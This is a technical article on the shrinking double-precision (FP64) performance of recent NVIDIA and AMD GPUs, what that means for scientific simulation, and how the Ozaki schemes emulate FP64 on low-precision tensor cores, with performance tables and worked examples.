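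An NVIDIA GPU can run FP64 calculations on its vector units, which suit any program, or on its tensor cores, which help only with dense matrix multiplication. The table gives NVIDIA's peak figures for both, in trillions of operations per second. The last column divides the FP16 speed by the higher of the two FP64 speeds.

| GPU | Year | FP64, vector | FP64, matrix | Fastest FP16 | FP16 ÷ FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
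| P100 | 2016 | 5.3 | – | 21 | 4 |
| V100 | 2017 | 7.8 | – | 125 | 16 |
| A100 | 2020 | 9.7 | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 34 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| B200 | 2024 | 37–40 | 37–40 | 2,250–2,500 | about 60 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1.2–1.3 | 1.2–1.3 | 2,250–2,500 | about 1,900 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 33 | 4,000 | 121 |

From the V100 to the H100, FP64 speed kept pace with FP16 speed because NVIDIA gave the tensor cores an FP64 mode in 2020 and made it much faster in 2022. In the B200, FP64 vector speed rose slightly but FP64 matrix speed fell by about 40 per cent, so the tensor cores no longer had an advantage in FP64.

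Published figures for these chips conflict in several places. The B200 and B300 have ranges because NVIDIA sells each chip in two versions, and the one for its large racks runs slightly faster than the one for ordinary eight-GPU servers. NVIDIA's tensor cores skip zeros only in formats of up to 32 bits, so *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) must be wrong to treat the B300's 1.3 as its speed with zeros skipped and 1.2 as its speed without. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (Lyu, Manjarekar and Bleier, 2026) gives the B200 "up to 74" trillion in one passage and 37 in another. The higher figure is exactly double the lower one, so it is probably either for two GPUs or based on the assumption that the tensor cores still double the speed.

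*Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, 2026) lists 33 trillion double-precision operations per second for both kinds of unit on NVIDIA's Rubin GPU. NVIDIA (2026) advertises 5,000 trillion for a rack of 144 GPUs, or almost 35 trillion each. The two figures are consistent, because 144 GPUs at 33 trillion each total 4,752 trillion, which rounds to 5,000 trillion.

The B300 has the same architecture and FP16 speed as the B200, but one-thirtieth of its FP64 speed. In exchange, the FP4 speed of the server version rose from about 9,000 trillion to 14,000 trillion operations per second. The B300 is therefore slightly better for AI than the B200 but useless for much simulation. Rubin is better at AI than either and has 25 times the FP64 speed of the B300. A regulator can therefore learn almost nothing about a chip's capacity for AI from its FP64 speed.

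### The trend across 102 GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the long-run trend using 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released up to 2025. They took each chip's theoretical peak, mostly from NVIDIA's documents, and fitted an exponential curve:

speed = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year and β the growth rate, so speed doubles every ln 2 ÷ β years. FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years. FP64 has two fitted curves, because some data-centre cards use chips closely related to gaming chips and have very few FP64 units. FP64 speed doubled every 2.05 years in GPUs with more than eight FP64 cores per streaming multiprocessor (the block of cores that NVIDIA repeats across a chip) and every 3.79 years in the rest. In the second group, FP64 speed per dollar took more than 14 years to double.

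The doubling time of 2.05 years averages a long rise with a recent fall. If FP64 performance had kept doubling at that rate from the H100's 67 trillion operations per second in 2022, a GPU in 2026 would reach about 260 trillion, but Rubin reaches only an eighth of that. The fast-growing group also excludes the B300, which had the steepest drop, because it has too few FP64 cores.

Del Sozzo and colleagues separately tracked the best GPU of each year, chosen by its average speed in FP16, FP32 and FP64. They counted tensor cores wherever a chip had them, and on that measure FP64 speed peaked in 2022 with the H100. On vector units alone, it peaked in 2024 with the B200. The 2022 peak is the relevant one for a chemist who multiplies dense matrices, and the 2024 peak is the relevant one for an engineer using a sparse solver.

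AMD reduced FP64 too, though by much less. The matrix FP64 speed of its leading AI GPUs fell from 163 trillion operations per second on the MI325X of 2024 to 79 trillion on the MI355X of 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD's best GPU of 2025 was nearly 63 times as fast in FP64 as NVIDIA's. This gap is mostly due to the B300's very low FP64 speed, since the MI355X is only about 1.2 times as fast as the H100.

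### How gaming cards lost double precision

NVIDIA had already limited double-precision (FP64) performance on its gaming cards. They have had slow FP64 for most of their history, and the gap has widened.

| Year | Gaming card | FP64 speed relative to FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GeForce GTX 480 | 1:8 |
| 2012 | GeForce GTX 680 | 1:24 |
| 2014 | GeForce GTX 980 | 1:32 |
| 2020 | GeForce RTX 3090 | 1:64 |
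| 2025 | GeForce RTX 5090 | 1:64 |

At first NVIDIA limited FP64 speed on gaming cards by restricting circuits that were present on the chip. In 2010, the GTX 480, a gaming card, and the Tesla C2050, a card for scientists, used the same chip design. The C2050 ran FP64 at half its FP32 speed, or 515 billion operations per second. The GTX 480 was faster in FP32 but ran FP64 at an eighth of that speed, or 168 billion operations per second. In 2013 the GTX Titan, an expensive gaming card, came with a driver setting that raised its FP64 speed to a third of its FP32 speed. Other gaming cards with the same chip stayed at a twenty-fourth.

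Later NVIDIA left most of the double-precision (FP64) circuits out of some chips, so a driver change could not restore the lost performance. In the Ampere generation of 2020, the data-centre chip GA100 has 32 FP64 cores in each streaming multiprocessor, while the GA102, which NVIDIA used in gaming cards and some data-centre cards, has two.

A manufacturer can divide one architecture into products for different markets and keep them apart for years, as happened with FP64. Scientists who needed fast FP64 had to buy the more expensive cards, while gamers were unaffected because games do not use it. Separating AI from games in the same way would mean removing from gaming cards something that AI needs and games do not. AI most needs low-precision matrix units, but games now use them too, so the precedent applies better to fast links and large memories.

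The B300 now has roughly the same ratio of FP64 to FP32 speed as a gaming card. It performs 75 to 80 trillion FP32 operations per second, but its FP64 speed is slightly lower than the RTX 5090's, which is about 1.6 trillion.

### A grid update on the B300

Low peak FP64 speed need not matter to a program that waits for memory most of the time. On the B300, however, NVIDIA cut the arithmetic so far that it became the bottleneck even for these programs. Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, illustrates this with the seven-point grid update:

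1. The update performs about 0.5 operations for each byte it fetches from memory.
2. The B300's memory delivers 8 trillion bytes per second, enough for 8 × 0.5 = 4 trillion operations per second.
3. The FP64 circuits can perform only 1.3 trillion, so two-thirds of the bandwidth goes unused.

The B300's ridge point, the intensity above which arithmetic rather than memory limits speed, is 1.3 ÷ 8, or 0.16 operations per byte. Almost every scientific kernel has a higher intensity. The next table applies the same calculation, using the vector units, to four GPUs and the three kernels for which Williams and colleagues gave intensities. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

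| GPU | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Ridge point | Sparse matrix times vector | Grid update | Fourier transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| B200 | 8 | 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| B300 | 8 | 0.16 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 31.5 |

The B300 is slower than the H100 on the grid update, although the H100 is three years older and has less than half the memory bandwidth. It runs the Fourier transform at a tenth of the B200's speed. Rubin has just enough FP64 throughput to keep up with its memory on all three kernels, and is at least about twice as fast as the B200. Its margin on the Fourier transform is only about 5 per cent, so FP64 throughput would limit a kernel with slightly more arithmetic per byte.

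The B300's tensor cores can perform 5,000 trillion FP8 operations per second, but they sit idle during an ordinary FP64 simulation. Matsuoka argues that software can use them to emulate double precision for most kernels, and he does not want the old double-precision circuits back.

### What supercomputer users object to

Dongarra, Reed and Gannon are longtime leaders in American supercomputing, and Dongarra helped create the Linpack benchmark. They write that the move to short formats "raises important concerns for traditional computational modeling", but they are at least as troubled by science's loss of influence over processor design. Scientific centres used to shape new processors by ordering the earliest and largest systems. The three argue that AI companies now place far larger orders, and that science has become "a specialized, policy-driven niche" on hardware designed for other customers.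 In *HPC In An AI World*, Reed (2026) calls the scientific community "an accidental passenger".

They also object to unequal access. Laboratories could once buy any leading microprocessor on the open market, but now Google, Amazon and Microsoft design some of the most advanced AI chips for themselves. Often only the companies' own AI teams and a few partners can use the newest generations and the largest clusters.

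Even so, Dongarra, Reed and Gannon advise scientists to adapt to the decline of FP64 by using high precision only where a calculation needs it for stability or accuracy, and lower-precision formats for the rest. They do not ask manufacturers to bring FP64 back. In their view, energy and data movement now limit computing more than arithmetic does, and they propose judging machines by the energy used per result that passes an accuracy test. They want a national programme to cut that energy to about a hundredth. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and Bayraktar, 2024) had also recommended mixed precision and emulation. Gunnels and Bayraktar work for NVIDIA, which has an interest in that recommendation.

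The decline of double-precision hardware matters a great deal to physicists and astronomers. Suarez, Amaya and colleagues (2025) report in *Energy Efficiency trends in HPC* that astrophysics and high-energy physics together account for between a quarter and a third of the available computing time on JUWELS, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany. They advise users in both fields on how to adapt their programs, and note that the arithmetic units in GPUs are increasingly designed for low precision.

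Lyu and colleagues, a group of computer engineers, make a more specific complaint in their study of the control system for the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned NASA space telescope. The telescope has to detect planets ten billion times fainter than their stars. To block the starlight, a computer must keep adjusting flexible mirrors, ideally tens to hundreds of times a second. Each adjustment requires multiplying stored matrices by a vector, and in FP64 these matrices take up about 110 GB.

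Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes two operations for every 8-byte number, so 110 GB of matrices requires 27.5 billion operations. The B300 could read the matrices in about 14 milliseconds, but at 1.2 trillion operations per second the arithmetic takes 23 milliseconds. The version of the B200 that Lyu and colleagues consider has slightly less bandwidth, at 7.7 trillion bytes per second, but still finishes in about 14 milliseconds. They estimate that three B200s could run the whole control loop 104 times a second, and conclude that commercial hardware will probably become less suited to such work.

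Their case depends on using FP64, which they say they chose to be cautious because nobody has properly studied how precision affects this kind of telescope. If FP32 turned out to be accurate enough, the matrices would shrink to 55 GB and the B300 would be as good as the B200 or better.

### Programs that manage with fewer FP64 units

Some supercomputing researchers doubted the value of so much FP64 hardware before the recent cuts. *Double-precision FPUs in High-Performance Computing* (Domke, Matsumura and colleagues, 2018) tested its value by comparing two Intel processors that differed mainly in their arithmetic units. Each core of the older Knights Landing had two vector units, and in Knights Mill Intel replaced one of them with units for neural networks. FP64 speed fell from 2.7 trillion to 1.7 trillion operations per second, while memory bandwidth stayed almost the same.

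They ran 20 small programs that stand in for real scientific applications, from weather and earthquakes to quantum chemistry. Supercomputing centres use them to choose new machines. Most ran about as fast on Knights Mill as on Knights Landing, and only six of the 20 appeared to depend mainly on the speed of arithmetic. Apart from Linpack, no program reached more than about a fifth of peak floating-point speed on any processor tested. Knights Mill's extra cores and faster clock gave it 15 per cent more cycles per second, but that was not enough to change the overall result.

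Domke and colleagues also cite a purchasing decision at NASA's Ames Research Center. In 2016 the centre considered new processors with twice the peak speed of its old ones but almost the same memory bandwidth. Its programs gained so little from them that it upgraded only part of its supercomputer.

The Intel result is good evidence that many programs can manage with fewer FP64 units, but it does not show that they can do without 64-bit numbers. Only four of the programs and benchmarks that Domke and colleagues examined used 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, and most of the rest relied on FP64. Intel's cut was also mild, removing about a third of the FP64 speed and lowering the ridge point from 6 to 4 operations per byte, which is still above the intensity of most simulation kernels. The B300 has 97 per cent less FP64 speed than the B200, and its ridge point is far below the intensity of most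 kernels. The Intel result therefore supports a cut the size of Rubin's much better than one the size of the B300's.

Some programs don't need 64-bit numbers for most of their work, as the OpenFOAM tests of smooth flows showed. Since 2021 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its main forecasts mostly in FP32. But developers who move a program to FP32 have to find the few calculations that still need FP64 and check the results again. A national laboratory may have the resources to do this for its most important programs, while a small research group with an old program may not.

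### Small markets in the slow lane

Neil Thompson, who also worked on the study of 102 NVIDIA GPUs, and Svenja Spanuth offered an economic explanation for this kind of decline in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021). For decades, they argue, better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for still better processors. Users with unusual needs benefited as much as anyone because they bought the same chips.

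Specialised chips made little sense while general-purpose ones improved quickly. If general-purpose chips gain 50 per cent a year, they catch up with a specialised chip that is ten times as fast in less than six years. At 10 per cent a year they need about 24 years, which gives the specialised chip's designers far longer to recover their costs. As progress slowed, large groups of users whose programs suited specialised hardware began to switch to it. This left less money for developing general-purpose chips, which then improved even more slowly, giving other users a reason to switch.

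Thompson and Spanuth describe users left behind by specialised hardware as being in the "slow lane". Users end up there if specialised hardware would not speed up their programs much, if they are too few to pay for their own chip, or if they cannot combine their demand. The last two conditions put scientific computing at risk, because it has few users compared with AI and their programs differ widely.

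The argument explains the decline of FP64 well, but AI companies have also paid for the faster memory that many scientific simulations need. Those simulations will keep benefiting as long as NVIDIA leaves enough FP64 hardware on the chip to use the bandwidth.

### AMD's MI430X and NVIDIA's Rubin HPC

In November 2026 both AMD and NVIDIA presented GPUs for simulation, so the scientific market is apparently large enough to justify its own chips.

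AMD's next generation includes the MI455X for AI and the MI430X for science and government customers. *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the MI430X performs 288 trillion native FP64 operations per second, nearly nine times as many as Rubin and slightly more than the old NVIDIA trend would have predicted for 2026. It has 432 GB of HBM4 with a bandwidth of 23.3 trillion bytes per second. AMD considers emulation an inadequate substitute for this hardware in many programs.

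How much a scientist gains from the MI430X's extra FP64 units depends on the program. On the seven-point grid update, memory limits the MI430X to 11.7 trillion operations per second, only about a fifth more than Rubin's 9.6 trillion. The extra units help mainly with dense matrices and other kernels that do a lot of arithmetic on each number. AMD projects that the MI430X will be four to five and a half times as fast as its older MI300A on four scientific benchmarks, but these figures are based on engineering models and targets for early chips. On Linpack, the projected speed is about 66 per cent of the peak.

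The MI430X is also a capable AI chip. Its FP4 speed of 9,200 trillion operations per second is about a quarter of Rubin's, but equals that of the B200, which was NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2024. Exempting the MI430X from a restriction because of its strong FP64 would let buyers obtain a powerful AI accelerator. The links between its GPUs would limit it more than its arithmetic speed. AMD connects the GPUs directly in groups of four, and each can send 384 billion bytes per second to the others. Rubin's NVLink is several times as fast and joins 72 GPUs.

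NVIDIA announced its own simulation GPU, Rubin HPC, at the SC26 supercomputing conference on 16 November 2026. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it will ship in 2028. The chip will have a new version of NVLink and more than 50,000 CUDA cores, the general-purpose cores in the vector units. That is at least 74 per cent more than Rubin's 28,672.

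TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) describes a feature for programs that leave cores waiting while they fetch scattered values from a large dataset. The feature speeds up sparse matrix operations, grid updates, sorting, and summing many values. Tensor cores help least with these kernels. NVIDIA also promises to increase data throughput along with arithmetic throughput.

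NVIDIA has not said how much FP64 performance the chip will have. Its memory, power consumption and price are also undisclosed (Peddie, 2026, *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation*). If NVIDIA kept Rubin's clock speed and FP64 performance per core, 50,000 cores would give about 58 trillion FP64 operations per second, a fifth of the MI430X's speed. For programs limited by memory, the unknown memory bandwidth matters more than FP64 speed.

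NVIDIA is selling Rubin HPC for financial risk analysis and genomics as well as climate and engineering models, because these programs fetch data in a similar way. It also expects AI agents to propose many more materials, molecules and designs than people could, all of which would need testing in simulation. In Thompson and Spanuth's terms, NVIDIA is combining demand from several small groups to cover the cost of a chip. If that works, simulation will depend less on AI accelerators after 2028. Simulation would also become a larger part of AI research, which would make the two harder to separate by use.

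### What the new supercomputers are buying

Laboratories that need machines before 2028 are mostly choosing between NVIDIA's AI GPU and AMD's scientific one. In June 2026 NVIDIA listed five supercomputers that will use its Vera Rubin platform, which combines Rubin GPUs with NVIDIA's Vera processors:

- Blue Lion, at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany, which is due to start in 2027 and to have about 30 times the computing power of the centre's present system;
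- Doudna, the next main supercomputer of the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California;
- Mission, Vision and Veritas, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, the first of them for national security work.

Other centres have chosen the MI430X, including Oak Ridge National Laboratory for Discovery, the successor to Frontier, and the European Union's supercomputing programme for Alice Recoque in France.

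The Rubin machines have modest native FP64 performance. Los Alamos is buying Mission for its memory bandwidth and AI performance, with enough FP64 to complement them. Tech Defused's *Nvidia pushes agentic AI into supercomputing with Vera Rubin* puts Mission at 2,160 Rubin GPUs, which would have a combined FP64 peak of about 71,000 trillion operations per second. Titan reached about 27,000 trillion in 2012, with nearly nine times as many GPUs. Over the 14 years from Titan to Mission, the FP64 peak has risen less than threefold, while total GPU memory bandwidth has risen about ninefold.

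These orders also show how little influence scientific buyers have over NVIDIA. Mission, Vision and Veritas will have about 4,000 Rubin GPUs in total. NVIDIA ships more than 1,000 racks of 72 GPUs every month, so it delivers 4,000 GPUs in about two days.

All five Rubin supercomputers use the same GPU as the AI industry, mostly in NVIDIA's four-GPU configuration. A rule restricting Rubin would also restrict hardware for climate modeling, fusion research and drug discovery, unless it exempted particular buyers or systems.

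## Emulating double precision on AI hardware

Software can produce double-precision (FP64) results from the low-precision numbers that AI chips multiply fastest. On Rubin, FP8 arithmetic is about 530 times as fast as native FP64, so emulation can be faster than the FP64 circuits if it replaces each FP64 multiplication with fewer than 530 in FP8. The best current method, the Ozaki scheme, needs about 37. It works well for large dense matrices, but researchers and chipmakers disagree about how much other simulation it can speed up.

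The scheme is named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, who published the original version with colleagues in 2012 and a different one, Scheme II, in 2025. Both versions multiply matrices, an operation that programmers call DGEMM when the numbers are in double precision.

### Scheme I: slices

Scheme I resembles long multiplication. To work out 37 × 52 with single digits, a person splits the numbers into 30 + 7 and 50 + 2 and multiplies every piece of one by every piece of the other:

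30 × 50 + 30 × 2 + 7 × 50 + 7 × 2 = 1,500 + 60 + 350 + 14 = 1,924

Only 3 × 5, 3 × 2, 7 × 5 and 7 × 2 need a multiplier, because the zeros can go back in afterwards. The Ozaki scheme does the same with binary digits and whole matrices. Software cuts every number in matrix A into short slices, which gives several matrices A₁, A₂ and so on, and does the same to B. The product is then

AB = sum of A_p × B_q over all pairs of slices p and q

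Each A_p × B_q is an ordinary low-precision matrix multiplication, which is what a tensor core does best.

The partial products have to be exact, or the errors would spoil the total. Multiplying two slices of b bits gives up to 2b bits, and adding up k such products can take another log₂ k bits. A tensor core that keeps its sum in FP32 has 24 bits for this, so the condition is

2b + log₂ k ≤ 24

An FP8 slice has four significant bits, which satisfies the condition for sums of up to 65,536 products. An FP16 number has 11, but only six are usable in a sum of 4,096 products. FP16 therefore loses much of its advantage over FP8 when the matrices are large.

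The 53 bits of an FP64 significand fit in 11 FP8 slices, because each slice's sign provides almost one extra bit. Multiplying every pair of slices takes 11 × 11 = 121 matrix multiplications. Skipping the products of the smallest slices reduces this to 66 but loses some accuracy.

Scheme I normally uses a little FP64 arithmetic to split the inputs and add the partial products. In *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, Mukunoki (2025) replaced this too with integer instructions, showing that a chip needs no FP64 circuits to multiply matrices at FP64 accuracy. Mukunoki ran the program on a GeForce RTX 5060 Ti, a gaming card that performs 95 trillion FP8 operations per second and 0.37 trillion in FP64. The method can reach at most 1/121 of the FP8 speed, or 0.78 trillion operations per second, which is about double the card's native FP64 speed. Mukunoki's aim was to explore what FP8 units can do rather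 than to set a speed record.

### Scheme II: remainders

Scheme II replaces slices with remainders. It picks several numbers, called moduli, that have no common factors, and does the calculation separately for each. With the moduli 11, 13 and 17, multiplying 37 by 52 goes like this:

1. Divide both numbers by each modulus and keep the remainders. For 37 they are 4, 11 and 3, and for 52 they are 8, 0 and 1.
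2. Multiply the remainders in pairs and take remainders again. 4 × 8 = 32 leaves 10 when divided by 11, 11 × 0 leaves 0, and 3 × 1 leaves 3.
3. Multiply the results 10, 0 and 3 by the fixed weights 221, 1,496 and 715, and add them up: 2,210 + 0 + 2,145 = 4,355. Each weight leaves a remainder of 1 for its own modulus and 0 for the other two.
4. Subtract 11 × 13 × 17 = 2,431 as often as possible without going below zero. Once is enough here, and it leaves 1,924.

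By the Chinese remainder theorem, 1,924 is the only whole number from 0 to 2,430 with the remainders 10, 0 and 3. If the true product were larger than 2,430, the method would return a wrong answer, so the software has to use enough moduli to cover the largest possible product. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of moduli, whereas in Scheme I it grows with the square of the number of slices.

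The product of two 53-bit significands can have up to 106 bits. With 8-bit integers (INT8), moduli can be as large as 256, and 14 of them cover that range. FP8 can represent every whole number only from −16 to 16, which limits the moduli to 32, and all the suitable moduli up to that size together cover less than 47 bits.

Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026) got round this in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* by storing each remainder as two FP8 numbers, which allows moduli of up to 1,089. Multiplying two such pairs would normally take four multiplications, but an old trick called Karatsuba multiplication does it in three. To multiply 37 by 52, for example, it calculates 3 × 5 = 15, 7 × 2 = 14 and (3 + 7) × (5 + 2) = 70. Subtracting 15 and 14 from 70 leaves 41, the number of tens that 3 × 2 and 7 × 5 would have given together. Each of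 the twelve moduli needs three multiplications, and one more helps to choose how to scale the inputs, for a total of 37.

### The cost on three GPUs

Dividing a chip's low-precision speed by the number of multiplications gives a ceiling on its emulated FP64 speed. The table lists this ceiling for the rack versions of the B200 and B300 and for Rubin, in trillions of FP64 operations per second.

| Method | Multiplications | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
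|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme I in FP8 | 121 | 41 | 41 | 145 |
| Scheme II in INT8 | 15 | 333 | 11 | 17 |
| Scheme II in FP8 | 37 | 135 | 135 | 473 |
| Native FP64 | – | 40 | 1.3 | 33 |

Emulation depends on whatever arithmetic AI chips provide. INT8 is by far the best format for emulation on the B200, but NVIDIA cut INT8 speed by about 97 per cent on the B300 because AI developers had moved to short floating-point formats.

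Matsuoka, the RIKEN director who wants software to replace FP64 circuits, uses the same count of 37 in his performance model and gets the same ceilings of 135 and 473. NVIDIA specifies about 200 for Rubin, or 42 per cent of the 473 ceiling. An earlier version of Matsuoka's paper put Rubin's ceiling at about 108, below NVIDIA's figure, because it used a third-party value for Rubin's FP8 speed that was less than a quarter of the official one.

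Shorter formats might help in future. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends both schemes to 4-bit formats. But Uchino and colleagues estimate that FP4 would need three multiplications for each one in FP8, so it is worthwhile only on a chip that runs FP4 far more than three times as fast as FP8, and Rubin runs it only twice as fast.

### Checking accuracy before multiplying

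Each FP64 number has its own exponent, so a tiny number next to a huge one keeps all its digits. Emulation converts the numbers to integers that share one scale along each row or column, which makes small numbers lose digits. A format wide enough for every FP64 value would need about 2,100 bits per number, which is far too many, so the software has to determine how many bits a particular pair of matrices needs.

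Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues (2025), who all work for NVIDIA, automated this decision in *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*. For each row of A and column of B, their method compares exponents:

extra bits = largest exponent in the row + largest in the column − largest among the products

If a row and a column both contain 2³⁰ and 1, in that order, the products are 2⁶⁰ and 1. The formula gives 30 + 30 − 60 = 0, because the smaller product is too small to affect the 53 bits of the answer. If the column contains 1 and 2³⁰ instead, both products are 2³⁰ and the formula gives 30. The row's 1 now affects the answer as much as its 2³⁰ does, so it must keep its digits.

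The software adds one bit for safety, so the second case needs 53 + 31 = 84 bits. That takes 11 INT8 slices instead of the usual seven, and about 2.4 times as many multiplications in Scheme I. A program can therefore slow down when its data change, even if its matrices stay the same size.

If emulation would be unsafe or too slow, the software switches to native FP64. The checks add less than 10 per cent to the running time. With 55 bits, the method was up to 2.3 times as fast as native FP64 on a GB200 system, which contains B200 GPUs, and up to 13.2 times as fast on the RTX PRO 6000, a GDDR card with little FP64 hardware. But the guarantee depends on having native FP64 circuits to fall back on, and these can be much slower. On a B300, a matrix that forced the switch would reduce the maximum speed from 135 trillion operations per second to about 1.3 trillion.

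### Measured speeds

In October 2025 NVIDIA added emulation to cuBLAS, its standard library of matrix routines, so existing programs could use it without anyone rewriting them for tensor cores. NVIDIA added Scheme II in November 2026 and reported up to 175 trillion FP64 operations per second on Rubin, 147 trillion on the GB200 and 37 trillion on the RTX PRO 6000 (NVIDIA, 2026). The Rubin result is 5.5 times the chip's native speed but below the 200 trillion in its specification.

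Rubin's INT8 units could not have produced this result, since they can reach at most 17 trillion. NVIDIA says Rubin introduces a number format called TI16 that accelerates both Ozaki schemes. This format probably accounts for most of the difference. NVIDIA's measurement therefore does not test Matsuoka's FP8 model, even though the two figures are similar.

Emulation speeds up whole programs less than their matrix multiplications because programs also do other work. NVIDIA tested a quantum chemistry method called CCSD, which calculates how electrons in a molecule affect each other. With emulation at full accuracy, it ran twice as fast on Rubin and 1.4 times as fast on the GB200. Using lower precision where chemists consider it safe raised these speedups to 5 and 3.5 times. BerkeleyGW, a program for studying materials, ran 6.6 times as fast on Rubin and 3.9 times as fast on the GB200. It multiplies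 complex numbers, and another new method cuts the real multiplications needed for each complex one from four to two.

Świrydowicz and colleagues, the AMD researchers who profiled 47 scientific workloads, also measured emulation using software from RIKEN. AMD has an interest in showing emulation's limits, but the team's results for large matrices support NVIDIA's. The table gives speeds for square matrices in trillions of FP64 operations per second. The emulation used 16 moduli for INT8 and 12 for FP8. The GB300 contains the rack version of the B300.

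| Rows and columns | MI355X native | MI355X INT8 | B200 native | B200 INT8 | GB300 native | GB300 FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38 | 7 | 27 | 8 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 4,096 | 66 | 66 | 35 | 74 | 1.1 | 31 |
| 16,384 | 69 | 124 | 36 | 131 | 1.1 | 64 |
| 32,768 | 66 | 134 | 36 | 127 | 1.1 | 74 |

For matrices with 1,024 rows, emulation is several times slower than native FP64 on the two chips with good FP64 hardware. At 32,768 rows, it is 2 to 3.5 times as fast. Larger matrices gain more because multiplying matrices with n rows takes n³ steps, while converting the inputs and reassembling the results takes only n². On the GB300, emulation is faster than native FP64 at almost any size, mainly because the chip's native FP64 is so slow. A GB300 using emulation overtakes a B200 running native FP64 only at about 8,192 rows.

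Uchino and colleagues also found that emulation was faster on a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5080. For output matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, emulation in INT8 was 7.4 to 24 times as fast as native FP64, depending on the length of the sums. Emulation therefore partly undoes the separation that NVIDIA created between gaming and scientific cards by limiting FP64 on gaming cards. With emulation, the RTX PRO 6000, which is closely related to gaming cards, reaches 37 trillion operations per second, more than Rubin's native FP64 speed.

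### Matsuoka's case for FP8

Matsuoka argues that FP8 matrix multiplication can do most of the multiplying in the main types of scientific kernel, including those that don't use dense matrices, with FP64 accuracy and no loss of speed. FP64 would then be a guarantee about the accuracy of results, and chips would not need large FP64 circuits to provide it.

Matsuoka starts from a list of recurring patterns in scientific programs, such as dense matrices, sparse matrices, grids and Fourier transforms, which computer scientists at Berkeley called "dwarfs". He builds each pattern from Ozaki multiplications, solvers from the patterns, and applications from the solvers. If every pattern runs well in FP8, programs made of those patterns should too. Matsuoka acknowledges that the list is a rule of thumb, so his argument covers only the patterns he examined.

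In the roofline model, the B300's FP64 circuits are too slow to keep up with memory, even on the seven-point grid update. Emulation raises the maximum arithmetic rate from 1.3 trillion to 135 trillion operations per second, so memory again limits speed, as it did on older chips.

This works only if the remainders stay in memory on the chip, because writing a dozen sets of them to HBM would use up the bandwidth that emulation is meant to free. Conversion, multiplication and memory transfers also have to overlap in time. The numbers in each row have to fit the chosen range, and rows that do not fit go to native FP64 circuits. Long sums use FP32 with a correction for rounding errors. So FP8 is not literally all a scientist needs, and Matsuoka describes his paper's title as the name of a research programme.

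### The missing conversion cost

Bayraktar, Gunnels and Caday of NVIDIA reviewed the paper and found that the model had left out a large cost. Before a tensor core can multiply anything, the GPU's general arithmetic units have to scale and round every input and find its remainder for each modulus. Matsuoka added this cost to the model, using an estimate of 16 integer instructions per modulus for NVIDIA's current software. For a matrix multiplied by a single vector on the B300, the figures are:

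1. Twelve moduli at 16 instructions each make 192 instructions for every number.
2. The chip performs about 75 trillion integer instructions per second, so it can convert 0.39 trillion numbers per second.
3. The memory delivers 8 trillion bytes per second, or 1 trillion FP64 numbers, so more than half of the bandwidth goes unused.
4. Each number takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which gives 0.78 trillion operations per second. The B300's native FP64 circuits manage 1.3 trillion.

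Emulation therefore performs worse than even the weakest FP64 hardware on any recent NVIDIA data-centre flagship. Matsuoka accepted the objection, moved sparse and dense matrix-vector products back to native FP64, and reduced his claims for grid updates. The objection is more credible because it came from NVIDIA, which would benefit if the original claim were true.

Converting a matrix once and reusing the result would avoid much of the conversion overhead, and *You Only Convert Twice* (2026) extends Scheme II to chains of multiplications on multidimensional arrays. Better software might also reduce conversion from 16 instructions to between four and six. The NVIDIA reviewers put the break-even point for matrix-vector products at about seven instructions. Matsuoka also proposes a small circuit that would convert numbers on their way from memory and remove the overhead entirely, but no chip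 has one.

### Dense, sparse, stencil and Fourier kernels

Emulation clearly succeeds on dense matrices, although its speed depends on their size. By Matsuoka's figures, conversion takes longer than multiplication for matrices with fewer than about 350 rows on the B300 and 1,200 on Rubin. The threshold is higher on Rubin because NVIDIA sped up the FP8 units much more than the units that do the conversion. For very large matrices, the converted data do not fit on the chip, so the GPU has to convert the same numbers repeatedly. He estimates that this limits Rubin to about 235 trillion operations per second, half of the ceiling, or 148 trillion with a more cautious assumption about integer speed. Matsuoka developed the dense case further in a companion paper, *Ozaki 2.5* (2026).

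Emulation does little or nothing to speed up calculations with sparse matrices. Tensor cores handle at least eight vectors at a time, so an iterative solver, which supplies only one, wastes seven-eighths of their work. A solver applies the same matrix many times and could keep it in converted form. But each nonzero number then takes 34 bytes instead of 12, including its position, and reading the extra bytes reduces the speed to about 35 per cent of what memory would otherwise allow. Storing the converted matrix therefore makes sense only if it is small enough to stay in the chip's caches. The B300 also has little to gain from emulation, because at 12 bytes per nonzero its memory supports only 1.33 trillion operations per second, and its FP64 circuits almost reach that already.

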